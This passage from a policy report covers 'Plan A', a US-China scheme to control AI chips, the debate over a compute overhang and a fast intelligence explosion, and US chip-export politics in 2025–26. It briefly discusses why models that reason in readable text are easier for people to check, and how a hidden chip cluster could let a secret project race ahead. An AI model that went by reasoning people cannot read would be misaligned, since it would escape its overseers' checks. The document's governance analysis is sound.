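The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan. Companies keep training better models under a rising limit on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to study alignment, which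 means making sure that AI systems have the goals people want them to have.

According to Forethought, the plan would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. That is about 4.6x a year for nine years, close to today's pace. The plan also slows algorithmic progress, so that most of the improvement comes from larger runs.

Because algorithms are much harder to contain than chips, the plan makes research public and regulates what companies may run in large data centres. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, quotes a second argument for openness, that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them.

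Compute may also be a safer route to better models. A developer with plenty of chips can use a very large model that reasons in readable text, which people can check. A developer with fewer chips may turn to smaller models that reason in numbers nobody can read, because these are more efficient.

The AI Futures Project did not choose a longer or complete halt, partly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Another concern is the missing 1.5% of chips, which would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. By the plan's estimate, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A hidden cluster also matters less to the balance of power if legal clusters keep growing, although it could still train a dangerous model.

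### Forethought's objection

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that Plan A would create a huge overhang. According to a supplement to the plan, the world's chip stock would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly until 2040, giving roughly 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. At that rate, the 98x overhang in the five-year example would build up in about three years.

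The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with little human help. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times faster, so

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

With 100 times the compute, the speed-up would be 5², or 25x. With 10,000 times, it would be 5⁴, or about 600x. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

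The plan would also build up a software overhang. Researchers would publish methods that companies were forbidden to use, so a country that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once. More countries and companies would have enough chips to try.

The formula probably exaggerates the speed-up. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If each of ten experiments takes a week and depends on the one before, the work takes ten weeks however many chips are available. *Plan A by AI 2040* also argues that speed is probably not the main source of risk. Researchers would know more about alignment in 2033 than in 2030, which might make even a faster explosion safer.

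Forethought concedes that the overhang matters little to someone who already thinks an explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone. It matters far more if a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the plan would then create the danger it was meant to avoid.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project proposes making the growth in chips reversible. The United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If either side cheated, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the data centres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

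Forethought doubts that a shutdown mechanism would work. Inspectors might need several days to notice a violation, and by then a fast intelligence explosion could be over. The cheating country could also have disabled the mechanism or copied its models elsewhere.

Even a government that noticed the cheating in time might not enforce the agreement, because it would lose its own data centres too. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the victim from responding. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because destroying all compute except the reserves that both countries keep in storage would leave it much further behind. In the plan's 2040, the United States has almost twice as much compute as China overall, but ten times as much in those reserves. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country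 could quickly rebuild.

Forethought suggests doing the opposite at first, by banning new chips and factories and letting software improve slowly. This would avoid the hardware overhang, but better software could leak to secret projects. To reduce that risk, developers could favour scale-dependent methods, which help little on a small hidden cluster, and design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips.

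As Forethought argues elsewhere, algorithms would also be harder to hold back while compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers could hardly miss the improvement.

Davidson is not sure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with software progress because that makes it easier to change course. A government that had limited chips could allow more later, although building them would take time. A government that had let the stock of chips grow 100-fold would have to persuade companies and voters to destroy it. The AI Futures Project says that a full shutdown, an alternative it calls Plan S, might be better than its own plan.

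## Can limits on chips be passed and kept?

Even a limit that leaves existing chips alone needs enough political support to become law and to outlast the government that adopted it. In the United States, members of both parties want China to get fewer advanced chips, but companies and the White House have defeated or reversed several attempts to make that happen. None of the main chip bills in Congress would limit how many chips American companies may buy, and such a limit would cost far more than limiting China's supply.

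### Who would pay for a limit

Nvidia would probably lose the most. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives the breakdown:

| Source of revenue | Revenue (billions) | Share | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale customers (owners of the largest data centres) | $60.1 | 52% | 71% |
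| AI clouds, industry and other businesses | $47.5 | 41% | 195% |
| Edge computing (products used outside data centres) | $8.2 | 7% | 42% |

There is no separate figure for gaming, but Nvidia's whole graphics segment had revenue of $9.8 billion, so gaming cards probably account for less than a tenth of the company's sales.

An export ban costs Nvidia little now. Its H200 and related sales to China made up only 2% of the quarter's revenue, and other customers are waiting to buy whatever China does not. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects for longer-term reasons. He has argued for years that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. The Dutch company ASML has more to lose right away from limits on chipmaking equipment, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue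 to come from China.

A cap on worldwide production would threaten the 93% of Nvidia's revenue that comes from data centres. The company expects sales to grow about 75% in its next fiscal year. It has committed $390 billion to suppliers for memory, manufacturing capacity and other inputs, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It is also providing $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. If governments halted chip production, suppliers, lenders and builders would lose money along with Nvidia, and the possible losses grow with every contract. Barnett's *The Closing Window* names investment that assumes continued progress as one of the things that make restraint politically harder.

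Shareholders would also lose money. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned in November 2026. A scandal caused the loss, not a chip limit, but the loss shows how much wealth depends on Nvidia.

Hospitals, universities and engineering firms use the same processors, although the published figures do not show how much of the $47.5 billion serves science or medicine. Under a production cap, these buyers would have to bid against cloud companies for a fixed supply, and many would lose unless the law reserved chips for them. Gamers would pay more if the cap included gaming cards, but they might pay less if it exempted them, because factories and memory suppliers would have spare capacity.

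Some companies would gain from limits on chips. A cap would make chips already in data centres more valuable and protect their owners from new competitors. An export ban helps Chinese chipmakers by removing their best foreign rival, and helps American buyers who would otherwise wait longer for chips. How companies lobby therefore depends on the kind of limit.

### Why a reporting duty is easier to pass

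California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report on their models. Reporting takes staff time and may reveal embarrassing incidents, but it does not stop anyone from buying or selling chips. The laws also apply to few companies, some of which already publish similar information.

A limit on chips has richer and more numerous opponents. A few large firms each stand to lose billions of dollars, far more than lobbying costs. Individual gamers and researchers lose much less and have little reason to organise, but there are millions of them, and they vote. Chip companies can also present their own losses as losses to gamers and researchers.

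Reporting laws are not easy to pass either. Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, and New York removed several of its strictest provisions. Still, three states have such laws, while Congress has yet to pass any of the recent AI chip bills. The American chip controls in force come mainly from the Commerce Department, which can issue or withdraw a rule without a vote in Congress.

### Gaming PCs and the AI Diffusion rule

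Nvidia campaigned publicly against the AI Diffusion rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. In a January 2025 statement, the company called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages that officials had drafted in secret. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, wrote that it would control technology already available in "mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware".

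The claim about gaming PCs is partly true. The best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, exceeded the performance limit in the export rules. But orders of up to about 5,000 of these cards a year did not count towards a country's allowance, and an exception from 2024 let sellers send such cards to many countries without notifying the government. The rule would therefore have had little effect on ordinary gamers, but it would have affected companies and governments that wanted tens of thousands of data-centre chips.

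Finkle's other, stronger argument was that controls on so many countries would weaken American companies abroad. Several American allies were also unhappy with their allowances. Finkle praised the first Trump administration's approach to technology about a week before the second took office. In May 2025, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia's campaign probably contributed to that decision, but the foreign protests and the change of president make it hard to say how much.

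### When older limits caught consumer products

An earlier case shows why a company might bring up gaming PCs. In 1999 the United States restricted the export of computers capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Officials had supercomputers in mind, but Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the limit. Apple made an advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer.

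President Clinton had announced a higher limit that July, but a 1997 law kept it from taking effect for six months. The government then raised the limit repeatedly, and in January 2002 President Bush announced a limit of 190,000, 95 times the level that had covered the G4.

In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 because its graphics hardware might help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth out of the country needed permission. The console cost 39,800 yen, so taking two required permission. Sony still launched it in the United States that October and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide.

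In both cases, officials set the limit at a dangerous level of performance, and ordinary products soon reached it. The exemption for gaming cards in today's export rules has the same weakness, because its limit is fixed and the RTX 5090 is already well above it. If officials raise the limit to keep up with games, as they did for desktop computers, they will also exempt more powerful chips for AI.

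### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, was an attempt to limit chip sales to China in a way that some large American companies could support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other arms-embargoed countries.

Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed the bill, which would have given cloud companies priority for scarce chips. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025), the cloud companies also wanted a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, which would have made it easier to run data centres abroad. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* notes that Meta and Google took no public position.

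Nvidia replied that no American customer was waiting behind a Chinese one. Tom's Hardware called this technically true, because Chinese buyers could then get only weaker versions of Nvidia's chips. Later that month, Trump weakened this defence by announcing that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, mainly criticises the act because it would cover even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

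The White House also opposed the bill, which it thought would undermine a strategy of selling American chips around the world. In September 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop the bill, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). On 9 October the Senate nevertheless passed its version of the annual defence bill, with the GAIN AI Act included, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)).

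The House version did not contain it, and in December negotiators left it out of the final text. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the world, had supported it, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described the omission as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon and for politicians who want a harder line on China.

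Nvidia spent an estimated $3.5 million to $5 million. The lower figure is for 2025 and was reported that November, and Banks mentioned the higher one at a hearing a year later. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in $5 million of revenue about every six minutes.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales revived part of Banks's idea by forbidding exports to China that reduce the capacity available to American customers. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had fought his bill, which Huang had called "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

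### The chip bills of 2026

Lawmakers next proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would have written existing limits on chip sales into law. They then proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

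Opponents say this would slow exports and damage American industry. *Say no to veto* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls the power a congressional veto. The power would be weaker than that term suggests. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers, so a president who had approved a sale would usually win.

The bill's ban on the best chips matters more. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Senate version. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, says this version would also speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies. Cloud companies had wanted a similar concession in the GAIN AI Act. By July senators had shortened the ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwells from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished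 by Senator Jim Banks's office.

A companion bill, the MATCH Act, would push American allies to stop selling certain chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with the allies and then impose their own controls on foreign companies. An earlier text would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines already in China, but lawmakers have softened this to require American permission.

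The Senate added both bills to its defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers the tracking of exported chips. The bills had broad support before November, but a scandal at Nvidia greatly increased it. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. Megaspeed was already under investigation over chip smuggling. Huang admitted an affair with her, resigned, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. China says the espionage claim is unfounded.

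On 3 December, senators of both parties questioned Huang in public. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said after an earlier session that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

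The same day, all three bills received their last approval for the final defence package, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. They were not yet law on 4 December, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill itself. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill, because he wants more military spending. An advocate for the bills put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, but he gave that estimate before the news of the final approval, so the odds are probably better now.

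### Keeping a limit in force

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule lasted about four months before the next administration abandoned it. The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 held for about three months before the government relented. A statute is harder to reverse, which is one reason Congress wants to write limits into law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act may not last long either. Lau and colleagues report that a draft circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but according to Eastland, the ban in the version that leaders cleared would last at least 18 months. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the ban could end in mid-2028, while he was still president. By then Blackwell would be two years behind Nvidia's newest chips, and officials could argue, as they did for the H200, that selling an older generation does little harm.

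A limit also depends on the officials who enforce it. According to the New York Times, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The government put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the story became public.

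Warren told the hearing that Trump still owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also holds shares. Her opening statement also lists donations by Huang and Nvidia to causes connected with Trump (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he was unaware of Trump's stake and did not think Trump expected anything in return for his help. These are accusations, and investigators have not shown that money influenced any licence. But officials who profit from chip sales will find it harder to persuade anyone that they are enforcing limits on those sales.

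### Where the AI companies stand

Anthropic has been the most active supporter of chip limits among the large AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Warren in February 2026, shortly before she announced her bill with Banks (Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026)). In September the company left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, because the group opposed all three bills. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among the remaining members.

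The trade group called its opposition the "broad consensus position" of its members. That does not show how strongly OpenAI or Google holds that position, since a company may stay in a trade group for many other reasons. OpenAI also has a reason to avoid a fight with Nvidia, which is supporting the credit for the Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to use.

AI developers and chipmakers have different interests. Nvidia gains from every additional buyer, including Chinese ones. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so an export ban could give it cheaper chips and weaker rivals, though its concern about security may still be sincere. Google competes with Anthropic in models but also designs its own AI chips, so it has reasons both to support and to oppose a ban.

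Support for an export ban is weak evidence of how these companies would respond to a cap on their own chips. Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace of AI development in 2026, but the step they promised was to admit outside evaluators. A production cap would restrict their growth as well as Nvidia's sales, and might preserve any lead the largest chip owners already had.

### China's measures against Nvidia chips

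Beijing has also made it harder for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The same month, China's market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law. China later approved some H200 purchases but held back many deliveries, a policy Lawfare describes as approving and throttling the same chips at once.

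Records released by Mast's committee show that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that summer came to about 2% of that number. Tencent and Alibaba, which together had approval for 225,000 chips, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

These measures mean an American export ban would cost Nvidia less, because it has fewer Chinese sales to lose. Eastland reports that the company already tells investors to expect no revenue from China. But the measures also weaken the ban as a bargaining tool, because Beijing will concede little to get chips it is turning away. If China succeeds in making its own chips, American limits will matter less each year.

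### Could political will change quickly?

A year before the December 2026 hearing, the White House was lobbying to remove a chip limit from the defence bill. By November 2026, according to Mast, the White House had written provisions for the AI OVERWATCH Act that would stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Trump had still not endorsed the bills, but the Republican speaker of the House and the Democrat due to replace him both wanted chip restrictions in the final text.

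Voters have also become more interested in AI and data centres. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half said these issues had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats, many of whom had promised to deal with data centres, won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and gained six governorships. Lau and colleagues think the states may act before Congress does.

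But the poll does not show what those voters want, so it should not be read as support for a cap on chips. Someone worried about electricity bills may support a pause on local data centres and have no opinion on chip production. Someone worried about jobs may want controls on how employers use AI.

*The Closing Window* offers some support for the view that politics can shift. Barnett thinks the influence of AI companies is reversible, as is states' unwillingness to accept inspections or enforce an agreement. He thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. People who rely on AI for work, medical care or companionship may resist limits, though job losses or misuse could lead them to support limits instead.

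Most of the recent change in Washington concerns China. Congress was preparing to restrict chips for China while making it easier to install more of them at home. Warren told the hearing that she wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but added that people who disagree with her about regulation still oppose giving American AI technology to the Chinese military. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said he wanted American companies to lead the world. Two days before the hearing, the House had voted 249 to 176 for a bill to speed up permits for power plants and other projects, which supporters expect to speed up data-centre construction (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*).

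A worldwide cap would also need China's consent. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios and Reuters reported. The two governments could use these to discuss limits, but they have not agreed on any. Beijing regards the three chip bills as attempts to turn trade into a weapon, so the limits that are easiest to pass in Congress may make a joint limit harder to negotiate.

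Governments have overcome that much distrust before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites. He thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept comparable checks on AI today, but might if they came to fear that a race would end in catastrophe.
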